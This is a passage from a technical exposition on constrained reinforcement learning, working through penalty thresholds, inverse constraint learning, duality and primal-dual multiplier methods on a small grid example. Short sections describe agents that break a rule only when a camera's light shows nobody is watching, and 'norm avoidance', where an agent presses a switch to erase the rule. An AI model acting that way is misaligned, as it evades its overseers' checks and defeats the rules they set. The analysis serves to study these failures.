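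Over a whole episode, the extra reward adds up to the same total whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so dying never becomes the best policy. But an untrained agent responds to individual steps before it has learned what they lead to. Khabibullaev and Dandekar treat the death rates as exploratory. The gap between 53.3% and 56.3% is too small to show that the warning did harm, although it offered no visible protection. The potential based on the shortest open path sped up learning but didn't reduce early deaths either.

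### How large a penalty has to be

The agent does not get an ordinary penalty back. With a penalty $p$ for each entry, the straight route returns 46 − $p$ and the detour returns 44, so the detour is better when $p$ is more than 2. At exactly 2 the routes tie, and below 2 the optimal policy still breaks the rule.

The same reasoning gives a threshold for any finite problem in which at least one policy never breaks the rule. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ without the penalty, and $C(\pi)$ its expected cost, with no negative costs. Let $J_0$ be the best return of any policy that never breaks the rule. A discount or a time limit keeps all these numbers finite. With the penalty, a violating policy is worth $J(\pi)-p\,C(\pi)$, which is less than $J_0$ exactly when

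$$p>\frac{J(\pi)-J_0}{C(\pi)}.$$

The penalised task is an ordinary Markov decision process, so at least one of its optimal policies is deterministic, meaning that it makes no random choices. There are only finitely many deterministic policies to check, and the penalty has to exceed the largest ratio among those that break the rule:

$$p^*=\max_{\pi:\,C(\pi)>0}\frac{J(\pi)-J_0}{C(\pi)}$$

Above $p^*$, no randomized policy that breaks the rule can be optimal either. If one were, its value would be $J_0$, and lowering the penalty slightly, while keeping it above $p^*$, would raise that value above $J_0$. That is impossible, because $J_0$ is still the best possible value at the lower penalty. Below $p^*$, some policy that breaks the rule has a higher value than every policy that keeps it.

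The penalty needed to deter a policy depends on how much return the policy gains per violation. The penalty must exceed 2 if the policy gains 2 by entering the cell on every run, but it must exceed 200 if the policy gains the same 2 by taking a 1% risk of entering.

### Why designers rarely know the threshold

To compute $p^*$, a designer needs to know the best return possible while following the rule and the returns possible when breaking it, and knowing these would largely remove the need for a learning agent.

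The threshold also changes with the surroundings. Suppose episodes on the example grid end after 100 steps, and someone builds walls directly above and below the marked cell. The only way to the goal is now through that cell, so an agent that keeps the rule can only wait for the episode to end, with a return of −100. The straight route still returns 46, so the threshold rises from 2 to 146.

A designer who doesn't know the solution can still set a large enough penalty by using the limits on the return. In 100-step episodes with these rewards, the return before any penalty is always between −100 and 49, a range of 149. If moves never go wrong, a penalty of 150 is therefore enough for every arrangement of start, goal, walls and marks that allows the agent to keep the rule. If moves can go wrong, the designer also has to divide 150 by the smallest chance of a violation among all policies that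 risk one.

If rewards have no upper limit, no fixed penalty can prevent every violation. If the marked cell contains a prize whose size varies between runs, and the agent sees the size before it sets out, the straight route through the cell is better whenever the prize is greater than $p$ − 2. Raising the penalty makes violations rarer, but with no limit on prizes, some will still be large enough to make a violation worthwhile. An agent that trades shares could face choices like this, because a forbidden trade may occasionally offer more profit than anyone expected.

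Discounting can weaken a penalty that arrives late. Osei's robot loses 2 if it is still carrying dirt at step 40, and its training discounts rewards by 0.95 per step. Picking up a unit of dirt earns 1 immediately. If the robot picks it up 14 or more steps before the end, the discounted penalty is less than 1, since 2 × 0.95¹⁴ is about 0.98. Leaving the shaping bonus aside, picking up dirt and never delivering it is then better than leaving it on the floor. Delivering it is better still, so the best policy is the same, but a robot that hasn't learned the way to the bin has a reason to keep the dirt. The network's input also contains no clock, so the robot can't detect that the end is near. This may partly explain why the penalised robot still finished its test run with one undelivered unit.

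In practice, designers find a penalty weight by trial and error. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) write in *CSPO* that penalty methods need carefully tuned and often large weights. With a poorly chosen weight, the agent either keeps breaking the rule or becomes too cautious.

### Violations that go unpunished

The threshold rises if some violations go undetected. Suppose a camera checks the marked cell at random and catches 10% of entries. The straight route then has an expected return of 46 − 0.1$p$, so the penalty has to exceed 20. In general, if the detector catches a fraction $q$ of violations regardless of what the agent does, the designer has to divide the threshold by $q$.

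A penalty just above 20 would work in theory but would be hard to learn from. With a penalty of 25, the straight route returns 46 on nine runs out of ten and 21 on the tenth, for an average of 43.5, only 0.5 below the detour. The standard deviation of the straight route's return is 7.5, so even after 225 straight runs the standard error of the average is 0.5, as large as the difference the agent has to detect. There is also a 12% chance that the first 20 entries all go unpunished. A penalty of 100 raises the detour's advantage to 8, and the standard error falls to 8 after about 14 straight runs.

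These calculations assume that the agent can't tell when someone is checking. Suppose the camera has a light and catches half of all entries when the light is on but only 1% when it is off. A penalty above 4 keeps the agent out when the light is on, but the penalty must be above 200 to keep it out when the light is off. If nobody is ever watching when the light is off, the straight route returns 46 on those runs whatever the penalty, so no penalty is large enough. The agents on the absent-supervisor grid were in this position.

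An agent may also be able to change whether the rule applies. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, calls this "norm avoidance" and compares it to reward hacking. If a switch on the grid erased the mark, and pressing it took fewer than two extra moves, an agent facing a large penalty would press the switch and walk straight through the centre. A larger penalty would give it more reason to press the switch.

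### When even the careful route can break the rule

A penalty can also be too large. Suppose that an agent on the detour has a 10% chance of slipping into the marked cell, and that episodes end after 100 steps. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that a slip happens at most once per run and costs no extra moves, that the straight route always enters the cell exactly once, that an agent pushing against the outer wall never slips, and that there are no safer routes. The expected returns are then:

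| Penalty | Straight route | Detour | Waiting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 43.9 | −100 | Straight route |
| 10 | 36 | 43 | −100 | Detour |
| 1,000 | −954 | −56 | −100 | Detour |
| 2,000 | −1,954 | −156 | −100 | Waiting |

The detour beats the straight route once the penalty $p$ exceeds 2/0.9, or about 2.22. The detour also beats waiting as long as 44 − 0.1$p$ is more than −100, so $p$ must be below 1,440. Above that, the agent does best to stand at the wall until time runs out. This is a form of the inaction trap, and it occurs even though reaching the goal still earns 50.

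The general threshold gives the same number. Waiting is now the only policy that never breaks the rule, so $J_0$ is −100. The ratio is 146 for the straight route and 144/0.1 = 1,440 for the detour. The smallest penalty that guarantees no violations is therefore 1,440, and at that penalty the agent waits instead of doing its task.

A designer who wants the agent to be careful and still do its task has to set the penalty between 2.22 and 1,440. That range is wide in this example, but it depends on details unrelated to the rule. If the agent lost no reward by waiting, it would give up at a penalty of 440. If the chance of slipping were 50%, the detour would be the best choice only for penalties between 4 and 288.

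This situation is common outside toy examples. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) argue in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* that when outcomes are partly random, an agent can rarely eliminate the chance of a violation. They therefore prefer to limit the average cost.

### Learning the rule from people who keep it

Someone has to define what counts as a violation before it can be penalised, but experienced people often follow rules that nobody has written down. *Inverse constraint learning* estimates the cost function from records of what these people do.

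On the example grid, suppose several experts walk from the start to the goal and all take a six-move detour. A program given the reward function can infer that something on the straight route is forbidden, because each expert gives up 2 points to avoid it. Three cells lie between the start and the goal. If some experts leave the middle row in the second column and rejoin it in the fourth, they visit two of those cells, so only the centre can be forbidden. If they all go up on their first move and come down in the last column, the program can't determine whether one, two or all three cells are forbidden.

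Gaurav and colleagues turn this reasoning into an algorithm that repeats two steps until the policy behaves like the experts. It first finds the policy with the highest return whose average cost, under the current estimate of the cost function, stays within a budget. It then changes the estimate to make the policies found so far as costly as possible while keeping the experts' average cost within the budget. If the estimate on the example grid starts at zero everywhere, the first policy takes the straight route, and the second step raises the cost of the cells that only this route visits. They prove that an idealised version ends with a policy that produces the same runs as the experts', provided only one policy achieves the experts' return. The version they ran uses approximations and has no such guarantee.

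They compared it on two 7×7 grids with an earlier method for learning constraints and an adaptation of imitation learning, which trains an agent to copy the experts. The table gives the mean squared error between the true and estimated costs, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Grid A | Grid B |
|---|---|---|
| Gaurav and colleagues | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Earlier constraint learning | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Adapted imitation learning | 0.31 | 0.25 |

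Gaurav and colleagues report that the imitation method also found the right constraint on both grids, but spread the estimated costs more widely. On grid B it copied the experts' behaviour almost as closely as the new method did (a measured difference of 1.29 against 1.26), but on grid A it was much less accurate (1.76 against 0.36). A designer can inspect a learned cost function and use it to train other agents, but it affects them only once the designer subtracts it from their reward or limits it with a budget.

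These methods need to know the reward function because, as Liu and colleagues point out, different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same behaviour. An expert who always walks along the top row may be avoiding the centre or may prefer the top row. Experts also make mistakes, and Gaurav and colleagues expect that their method would learn constraints that make poor demonstrations look optimal. If an expert took a longer route out of habit, the agent would wrongly learn that the shorter route is forbidden.

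Demonstrations also give no information about forbidden cells that nobody has a reason to approach. Glazier and colleagues therefore measured how often their method reported constraints that did not exist, but not how many real ones it missed. A designer can't assume that a cell is allowed just because the method reported no constraint there.

How much a rule matters is harder to learn than where it applies. If the experts on the example grid never enter the centre, their behaviour fits every penalty above 2. Glazier and colleagues get more information by assuming that experts are imperfect and choose each route with a probability roughly proportional to the exponential of its total reward, penalties included. The straight route would then be $e^{2-p}$ times as common as any particular detour, where $p$ is the penalty. If it turned up one-twentieth as often, the penalty would be about 5.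 How often experts break the rule therefore indicates how large a penalty they attach to it, provided the assumption about their mistakes is right.

Glazier and colleagues tested this approach on random 9×9 grids with true penalties of 50. False reports became rarer with more demonstrations. The team also used constraints from one grid as the starting point for learning on another with a different layout. With 50 demonstrations on each grid, the program learned faster and earned more reward than when it started from nothing.

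## Whether a fixed penalty can replace a constraint

A large enough penalty can stop an agent from ever breaking a rule, but a designer may be willing to accept a few violations. On the example grid, a budget of 0.1 allows one entry into the marked cell per ten episodes. The best policy within that budget goes straight in 10% of episodes and has an average return of 44.2. To get the same behaviour without a budget, the designer would need a penalty under which every other policy scores lower.

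No such penalty exists. If the agent takes the straight route with probability $q$ and loses $p$ for each entry, its average return is

$$46q+44(1-q)-pq = 44+(2-p)\,q.$$

This is a straight line in $q$, so unless it is flat, it is highest at one end. If the penalty is below the threshold of 2, the agent enters on every run, ten times as often as the designer allows. If the penalty is above 2, the agent never enters and gives up the extra 0.2 that the designer would have allowed. At exactly 2, every value of $q$ gives 44, so the 10% policy is optimal, but so is every other mixture, including always entering.

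With a budget of zero the problem disappears, because any penalty above 2 gives the behaviour the designer wants.

A penalty on the excess alone would also work for the 10% budget. Suppose the designer subtracts $K$ times the amount by which the average number of entries exceeds 0.1. For any $K$ above 2, the best policy enters on exactly 10% of runs. But an ordinary reward function cannot include this penalty, because whether an entry exceeds the budget depends on what the policy does on other runs.

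### A problem with two states

In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Csaba Szepesvári (2020) gives an even smaller example. The agent starts in a left or a right state. On the left it can stay or move right, and on the right it can only stay. Each action earns a task reward and a second reward, and the average of the second must not be negative. Only the first action counts, because the discount factor is 0.

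| First move | Task reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on the left | 0 | 0 |
| Move from left to right | 1 | −1 |
| Stay on the right | 1 | 1 |

Szepesvári doesn't specify the probability of starting on the left. If that probability is 0.75 and the agent stays with probability $u$ when it starts there, the average task reward is 0.75(1 − $u$) + 0.25 and the average second reward is −0.75(1 − $u$) + 0.25. The second average is at least zero only if $u$ is at least 2/3. Staying more often than that reduces the task reward, so the best permitted policy stays with probability 2/3 and earns an average task reward of 0.5.

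A deterministic policy either always moves or always stays. Always moving gives an average second reward of −0.5, which breaks the constraint. Always staying is permitted but earns only 0.25, half as much as the random policy.

A fixed weight $w$ on the second reward fails here as it does on the grid. Moving right earns 1 − $w$ and staying earns 0, so the agent always moves if $w$ is below 1 and always stays if $w$ is above 1. If $w$ is exactly 1, all policies earn the same.

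The example also shows that a limit on an average links otherwise unrelated runs. Runs that start on the right collect more of the second reward than the limit requires, so runs that start on the left can collect less. If the chance of starting on the left falls from 0.75 to 0.6, the best policy stays there only a third of the time. In an ordinary Markov decision process, by contrast, a single policy is best wherever the agent starts.

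The best policy usually needs little randomness. Szepesvári cites a result from Eitan Altman's textbook on constrained problems that with $n$ limits, some optimal policy chooses at random in at most $n$ states. On the grid, the agent can always go right from the starting cell and make its one random choice in the next cell, going right with probability 0.1 and up with probability 0.9.

Even so, a company may not want to explain to a customer that a random draw determined how its software treated them. Szepesvári accepts this as a reason to prefer deterministic policies. But even checking whether any deterministic policy satisfies the constraints is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for every large problem.

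### Why the right multiplier is not enough

Optimisation theory offers a standard way to turn a limit into a price. For a policy with expected return $J(\pi)$ and expected cost $C(\pi)$, and a budget $d$, the Lagrangian is

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(C(\pi)-d\big).$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ acts as a penalty for each violation, and $L$ also adds $\lambda d$, which is the same for every policy. For each $\lambda$, the best policy maximizes $L$, and the optimal multiplier minimizes this maximum.

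On the grid with a budget of 0.1, the highest value is 46 − 0.9$\lambda$ when $\lambda$ is at most 2, because the agent then always enters. Above 2 it never enters, and the highest value is 44 + 0.1$\lambda$. The two lines meet at the optimal multiplier, $\lambda$ = 2, where both equal 44.2, the return of the best policy within the budget.

Setting the penalty to 2 and training the agent as usual may not solve the constrained problem. Szepesvári calls the belief that it will the "scalarization fallacy", where scalarization means combining several rewards into one number. With a fixed penalty, the task is an ordinary Markov decision process, which always has a deterministic optimal policy. In the two-state example, no deterministic policy solves the constrained problem, so at least one optimal policy for the penalized task fails to solve it.

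The wanted policy is only one of those that maximise the Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier. Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Every strategy has the same expected winnings against an opponent who plays each move with equal probability, but only playing the same way is safe if the opponent can change strategy. Similarly, the 10% policy is the only one on the grid that both maximises the Lagrangian at $\lambda$ = 2 and gives no reason to change the multiplier. The multiplier would need to be higher if the agent always entered and lower if it never did.

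*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a case where the multiplier contains no information. An agent has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much as possible of the rest in a base between them. It can stay in a region for as long as it likes but has to leave the base after one step. If both regions earn less than the base, the agent spends half its time in the base, which leaves less than the two-thirds the regions need. If one region earns more than the base and the other region, the agent stays there forever. The only other choice of interest is to make all three places earn the same, which makes every policy optimal. A policy that flips a fair coin at every step would meet both requirements, but an agent trained on these equal rewards has no reason to adopt it.

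### The case for stating the limit

On the grid, a penalty of 2 at least includes the wanted policy among the optimal ones. Some problems do not allow even that. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, use an example with a single number $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$:

$$\min_x\;\cos x\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sin x\le\epsilon$$

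As $x$ grows, the cosine falls and the sine rises, so the best choice is the largest $x$ the limit allows. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, that is $x=\pi/6$, where the cosine is about 0.87. If a fixed coefficient $c$ replaces the limit, the problem becomes minimising $\cos x + c\sin x$. This curve is an arch, so its lowest point is at one of the ends. If $c$ is below 1, the minimum is at $\pi/2$, where the sine is 1 and breaks the limit. If $c$ is above 1, the minimum is at 0, where the sine is 0 but the cosine is 1, its worst value. At $c = 1$ the two ends tie, and $\pi/6$ is worse than both.

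As on the grid, the fixed penalty fails because the limit allows some but not all of the restricted behavior. If $\epsilon$ were 0, any $c$ above 1 would give the right answer. The mathematical objection to fixed penalties is therefore weaker for absolute prohibitions than for budgets, although prohibitions are the rules people most often call non-negotiable.

Ramirez and colleagues have two other objections, which apply to both. One is the work of finding a coefficient. They trained a neural network that had to have at least half of its parameters set to zero. Two full training runs found one coefficient that removed too many parameters and one that removed too few, and it took five more full runs to come within one percentage point of the target.

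In another test, a classifier's average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 fixed penalty coefficients spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. They concede that a finer search might find a coefficient that works, so the test shows only that the useful range is narrow. An algorithm that adjusted the coefficient during training met the target with 15 of the 20 step sizes they tried.

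A penalty coefficient can also have a different effect from the one the designer intended. The full version of GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task, divides each attempt's advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. If every attempt in a group reaches the goal and they differ only in how often they broke the rule, this division rescales the differences to the same size whether the penalty is 0.01 or 1. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, tested this on a grid where a fifth of the cells were lava. The smallest penalty weight they tried, 0.01, already reduced lava visits almost to the minimum. Theory partly predicts that a small penalty would be enough there, because only reaching the goal earned a reward and a detour usually lost the agent nothing. But when they normalised the reward and the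 penalty separately before combining them, the same weights changed the agent's behaviour much more gradually.

The remaining objection of Ramirez and colleagues is about accountability. Anyone can check whether an agent meets a stated limit, and relaxing that limit is a visible decision. Lowering a penalty coefficient can have the same effect but look like routine tuning. On the example grid, raising the budget from 0.1 to 0.2 openly permits twice as many entries. Lowering the penalty from 2.1 to 1.9 looks like a smaller change, but it makes the optimal policy go from no entries to one on every run.

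### How far the case goes

Ramirez and colleagues limit their argument to non-negotiable requirements. If a robot should merely prefer quiet routes, no particular noise level separates acceptable from unacceptable, and a penalty describes the preference better than an arbitrary limit would. They also grant that fixed penalties fit into existing training software and often give acceptable results after moderate tuning, but they reply that an acceptable trade-off does not necessarily meet a requirement.

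Ramirez and colleagues also concede that a constrained problem can be hard to solve. Violations are estimated from small samples during training, so the estimates are noisy, and the algorithms may oscillate or diverge. A model that meets its limit on the training data may also exceed it on new data. Penalties have the same weakness, as they point out, but people could trust a stated limit more than they should.

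A driving test by Girgis and colleagues illustrates both sides. They trained a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters to plan a car's path for the next four seconds. A scene scores 0 overall if the car causes a collision, leaves the drivable area or breaks certain traffic rules. The table gives averages on real scenes from a difficult test set.

| Training | Overall score | Stayed in the drivable area | Progress |
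|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 78.9% | 0.836 |
| Equal fixed weights | 0.490 | 66.1% | 0.954 |
| Fixed weights chosen from earlier results | 0.623 | 76.5% | 0.890 |
| Constraints | 0.774 | 92.8% | 0.796 |

With fixed weights, reinforcement learning made the car go further and break the rules more often than before. Constraints had the opposite effect. But Girgis and colleagues tried only two sets of fixed weights, so better ones may exist. The constrained model also missed its target of 99% compliance with each rule, so the target is not a guarantee. On these scenes, about seven cars in a hundred left the drivable area, when the target allowed only one.

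### The reply from duality

The multiplier calculation on the grid gave 44.2, the same value as the constrained problem. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves more generally that the highest return within the budget equals the value of the Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier, provided the rewards are bounded and at least one policy stays strictly inside every limit.

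The result is surprising because the problem looks badly behaved. Suppose the agent goes right from the start with probability $a$, goes right again from the next cell with probability $b$, and otherwise takes a shortest detour. It enters the marked cell with probability $ab$, which is not linear in the two choices. Paternain and colleagues avoid the difficulty by describing a policy through how often it takes each action in each state:

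$$\rho(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{P}(s_t=s,\,a_t=a)$$

Both the expected return and the expected cost are weighted sums of these frequencies, so they are linear in $\rho$. If two policies have frequencies $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$, then any weighted average of $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ is also achieved by some policy. The best achievable return is therefore a concave function of the budget, so every point on its curve maximizes some weighted sum of return and cost. On the grid, the curve is a straight line from 44 at a budget of 0 to 46 at a budget of 1.

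The cosine example has such a dent because $x$ must be a single number. Choosing $x$ at random, with 0 half the time and $\pi/2$ the other half, would give an average sine of 0.5 and an average cosine of 0.5, much better than 0.87. A coefficient of 1 makes exactly those two values optimal. The cosine example does not carry over directly to reinforcement learning, because an agent that can randomise can already do this.

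Equal values are still not enough to identify the policy. Many policies tie under one penalty exactly where the curve is straight, and the 10% policy lies in the middle of a straight stretch. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note that the best constrained policies are a subset of those that are optimal at the right multiplier. If only one policy is optimal at that multiplier, the designer can recover it by ordinary training.

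In a small problem with known transitions, the designer can compute the random policy directly, without a multiplier. The objective and constraints are linear in the frequencies $\rho(s,a)$, so a standard linear programme finds the best frequencies. Dividing $\rho(s,a)$ by the total for state $s$ then gives the probability of each action in that state. Szepesvári describes this method.

The guarantee is weaker for neural networks, which can represent only some policies. If a network can match the action probabilities of any policy to within $\epsilon$ in every state, Paternain and colleagues bound the loss by a constant times $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount factor of 0.99, the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is 100. They acknowledge that networks in practice often produce only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance, so they cannot match every policy. For example, a network that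 draws its steering angle from a single bell curve can't pass an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half, because the curve would be centred on the obstacle.

Their own experiment shows the effect. An agent had to reach a goal by either a short, unsafe bridge or a long, safe one, while avoiding the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When the agent had a separate entry for every cell, the two values converged. When it had to treat groups of neighbouring cells alike, a gap appeared between them, and with the largest groups it learned no successful policy. An agent limited to deterministic policies would also have a gap on the example grid, because it could return at most 44 within the 10% budget, while the multiplier still gives 44.2.

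### What this means for the reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that every goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. Szepesvári concludes that the hypothesis is "limiting" for anyone who starts with a constrained problem. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) shows that a reward function that stays fixed over time cannot express a broad class of goals that includes constrained problems. The paper recasts these goals as a game in which one player chooses the policy and the other keeps changing the reward.

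*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) shows that the hypothesis holds exactly when a person's preferences satisfy the four classical axioms of expected utility theory, plus a fifth about how preferences carry over when something else happens first. Constrained goals can violate two of the classical axioms, independence and continuity.

Independence means that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, does not reverse a preference between them. With a budget of 0.1, the designer prefers always taking the detour, which returns 44, to always going straight, which exceeds the budget. Each policy can be mixed with the detour by using the policy on 5% of runs and the detour on the other 95%. The first mixture is still the detour and returns 44. The second enters the marked cell on only 5% of runs, which is within the budget, and returns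 44.1, so the designer now prefers it. No single reward can produce this reversal, because the average reward of a mixture is the weighted average of the rewards of its parts.

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that independence fails in the same way for living things, whose goals are often minimum requirements. A fixed formula can combine several drives into one number, so having several is not itself the obstacle. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, find that a single reward of the usual kind cannot express most tasks in each of three classes: tasks with several objectives, tasks that involve attitudes to risk, and tasks that depend on what could have happened.

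An absolute prohibition breaks the continuity axiom. Suppose the designer ranks the shortest detour, which returns 44, above an eight-move detour, which returns 42, and ranks the straight route last because it is forbidden. Continuity requires some random mixture of the shortest detour and the straight route to be exactly as good as the eight-move detour. But any mixture with a chance of taking the straight route is forbidden and ranks below the eight-move detour, while a mixture with no such chance is just the shortest detour, which ranks above it.

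A penalty of 10 still makes the shortest detour the best policy, but it ranks some policies that occasionally break the rule above others that never do. This matters if training stops short of the optimum. With that penalty, a policy that takes the straight route on 1% of runs and the shortest detour otherwise returns 43.92, which is more than the return from the eight-move detour that never breaks the rule.

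Single rewards remain popular despite these limits, and *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) attributes much of their appeal to computational convenience. A reward that depends only on the latest step suits the standard methods for planning and learning.

Designers can sometimes keep using those methods if they give the agent a memory. Suppose ten runs on the grid count as one long episode, and the agent can see how often it has entered the marked cell during that episode. A penalty above 2 for every entry after the first makes it best to enter exactly once in each block of ten, for an average return of 44.2. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues use a more general version, in which the agent sees the current multiplier as a running record of how far it has fallen short of each requirement. Using blocks of ten changes the rule slightly, since it forbids a second entry in any block even if the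 agent made none in the previous block. Many designers would find this closer to what they meant by one entry in ten.

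## Constrained optimisation: adjusting the penalty until the budget is met

A designer who knows the budget but not the right penalty can let the training algorithm set it. The algorithm trains the agent with some penalty, measures how often the agent breaks the rule, adjusts the penalty and trains again. Researchers call this Lagrangian or primal-dual training. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) describes it as the most common approach to CMDPs.

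### Two alternating updates

In round $k$, with a budget $d$ and a current multiplier $\lambda_k$, the algorithm does two things:

$$\pi_k\in\arg\max_{\pi}\,\big[J(\pi)-\lambda_k\,C(\pi)\big]$$

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\ \lambda_k+\eta\,[\,C(\pi_k)-d\,]\big)$$

Finding $\pi_k$ is ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty of $\lambda_k$ per violation. The algorithm then compares the agent's average number of violations with the budget. The multiplier $\lambda_k$ rises if the average is over budget and falls if it is under, and the step size $\eta$ sets how fast. Taking the maximum with 0 keeps the multiplier from going negative, which would reward the agent for violations.

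On the example grid, let the budget be 0.1, the step size 0.5 and the starting multiplier 0. The agent goes straight while the multiplier is below the threshold of 2 and takes the detour when it is above. At exactly 2 the two routes tie, and we assume the agent takes the detour. A round with a crossing raises the multiplier by 0.5 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.45, and a round without one lowers it by 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

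| Round | Multiplier | Route | Change per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0 up to 1.80 | Straight | +0.45 |
| 6 to 11 | 2.25 down to 2.00 | Detour | −0.05 |
| 12 | 1.95 | Straight | +0.45 |
| 13 to 21 | 2.40 down to 2.00 | Detour | −0.05 |
| 22 | 1.95 | Straight | +0.45 |

From round 12 the pattern repeats every ten rounds. The agent always crosses in one round and never crosses in the other nine, and its average return over the cycle is 44.2, the best that the budget allows. But neither policy is the one the designer wanted, and stopping the training at any round of the cycle leaves the designer with one of them.

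The early crossings also count toward the total, so the agent has crossed 14 times instead of the budgeted 10 after 100 rounds, and 104 times instead of 100 after 1,000 rounds. As long as the multiplier hasn't been held at zero, it equals $\eta$ times the total excess so far. It never rises above 2.40 here, so the excess is never more than 4.8 crossings and becomes a smaller share of all crossings as training continues.

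A smaller step size doesn't stop the agent from switching between always crossing and never crossing. With $\eta$ = 0.05, the multiplier stays much closer to 2, but the agent crosses 45 times before its first detour.

Most implementations change the agent's policy only a little in each round, rather than retraining it fully, before they correct the multiplier again, so behaviour lags behind the penalty. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues measured this lag on their monitoring problem, in which an agent has to divide its time between two regions and a base. The multiplier for one region passed the switching point at about the 382,000th run, but the agent didn't change its behaviour until about the 390,000th. Meanwhile the multiplier kept growing, which made the swings larger than with full retraining.

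Averaging over rounds hides these swings, a problem that Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) call "error cancellations" in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*. On the grid, the round with the crossing exceeds the budget by 0.9 and each of the other nine falls short of it by 0.1, so the ten differences add up to zero. Earlier theorems about primal-dual algorithms bound this kind of sum. If we count only the excess, the total grows by 0.9 every ten rounds, without limit. This total is the relevant one for a drone that learns while it flies, because flying more cautiously later doesn't undo a crash.

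### Mixing policies, or making the last one settle

The simplest remedy is to keep the policies from many rounds and pick one at random for each run. On the grid, picking from the policies of the last ten rounds gives an agent that crosses on 10% of runs.

This requires storing every network, which Calvo-Fullana and colleagues consider impractical. Averaging the networks' parameters is not a substitute. Suppose a single parameter $\theta$ sets the probability of crossing, $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, and in every ten rounds of training $\theta$ is 5 in one round and −5 in the other nine. Mixing the ten policies gives a crossing rate of about 10.5%, while using the average parameter, −4, gives 1.8%.

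Another remedy changes the objective so that the last policy is a good one. Müller and colleagues add a small reward for randomness, with weight $\tau$, and a term that pulls the multiplier towards zero. The reward for randomness removes the tie that causes the trouble. If we treat the choice between the straight route and the detour as one random decision, the best crossing probability becomes

$$q=\frac{1}{1+e^{(\lambda-2)/\tau}}$$

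which changes smoothly with the multiplier instead of jumping from 1 to 0. Every rate between 0 and 1 is now the unique best choice for some $\lambda$.

The pull on the multiplier shifts the result slightly, so the updates settle where the average cost exceeds the budget by $\tau\lambda$. With $\tau$ = 0.01 the agent on the grid would settle at a crossing rate of about 12%, and with $\tau$ = 0.1 at about 31%. A smaller $\tau$ brings the agent closer to the budget but needs smaller steps and more rounds. In *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, Ding (2023) had proved that a closely related scheme converges for a single constraint. Müller and colleagues extended the result to several constraints and to problems whose transitions the algorithm has to learn. Their proof covers problems with a finite table of states, not neural networks.

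### Damping the multiplier

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, treat the oscillation as a control problem. The standard multiplier adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control. Such a controller reacts late, because the sum is still high when the violations have already stopped. Stooke and colleagues add two terms:

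$$\lambda_k=\max\big(0,\ K_I I_k+K_P\,(C_k-d)+K_D\max(0,\,C_k-C_{k-1})\big)$$

Here $C_k$ is the average cost in round $k$ and $I_k$ is the running sum of $C_k-d$, kept from falling below zero. The proportional term, with weight $K_P$, responds to the current violation. The derivative term, with weight $K_D$, responds when the cost is rising, even if the cost is still within the budget. Setting both weights to zero gives the standard method.

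On the example grid, damping helps an agent that learns gradually, but not one that retrains fully in every round, because the best policy for that agent is still either always to cross or never to cross. If the gradual learner adjusts its crossing probability $q$ by following the gradient in very small steps, the standard multiplier makes $q$ and $\lambda$ circle around 0.1 and 2 without reaching them. With a proportional term, they spiral inwards, and the agent ends up with the 10% policy.

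Stooke and colleagues tested their method in Safety Gym, where simulated robots must reach goals among hazards. With the standard method, costs oscillated, or overshot and settled slowly, in most environments. A larger step size reduced the swings but also the reward, because the multiplier jumped between extremes. The proportional term removed most of the oscillation over a wide range of step sizes and kept the reward high.

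*Saute RL* (2022), however, found no significant difference between the damped and standard methods, even after considerable tuning. On a simulated car task, the damped method had a lower average cost (13.7 against 16.7), but the 1% of its runs with the highest cost reached at least 83, against 64 for the standard method.

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adjusts the multiplier with a more elaborate controller that includes the standard and damped updates as special cases. Belouadah and colleagues keep the multiplier update unchanged and add a correction to the policy's objective whenever the agent is over budget. The correction is stronger where changing the policy has less effect on the cost, so that the agent returns to the budget quickly without overshooting.

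### Giving the agent the multiplier

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues make use of the switching. They include the multiplier in the agent's state and train the agent on randomly drawn multipliers, so that it learns the best response to each. On the example grid, it would learn to go straight when the multiplier is below 2 and take the detour when it is 2 or more. The program starts updating the multiplier only once the agent is in use, correcting it after each run. The agent then crosses once in every ten runs, as in the table, but without further learning or lag.

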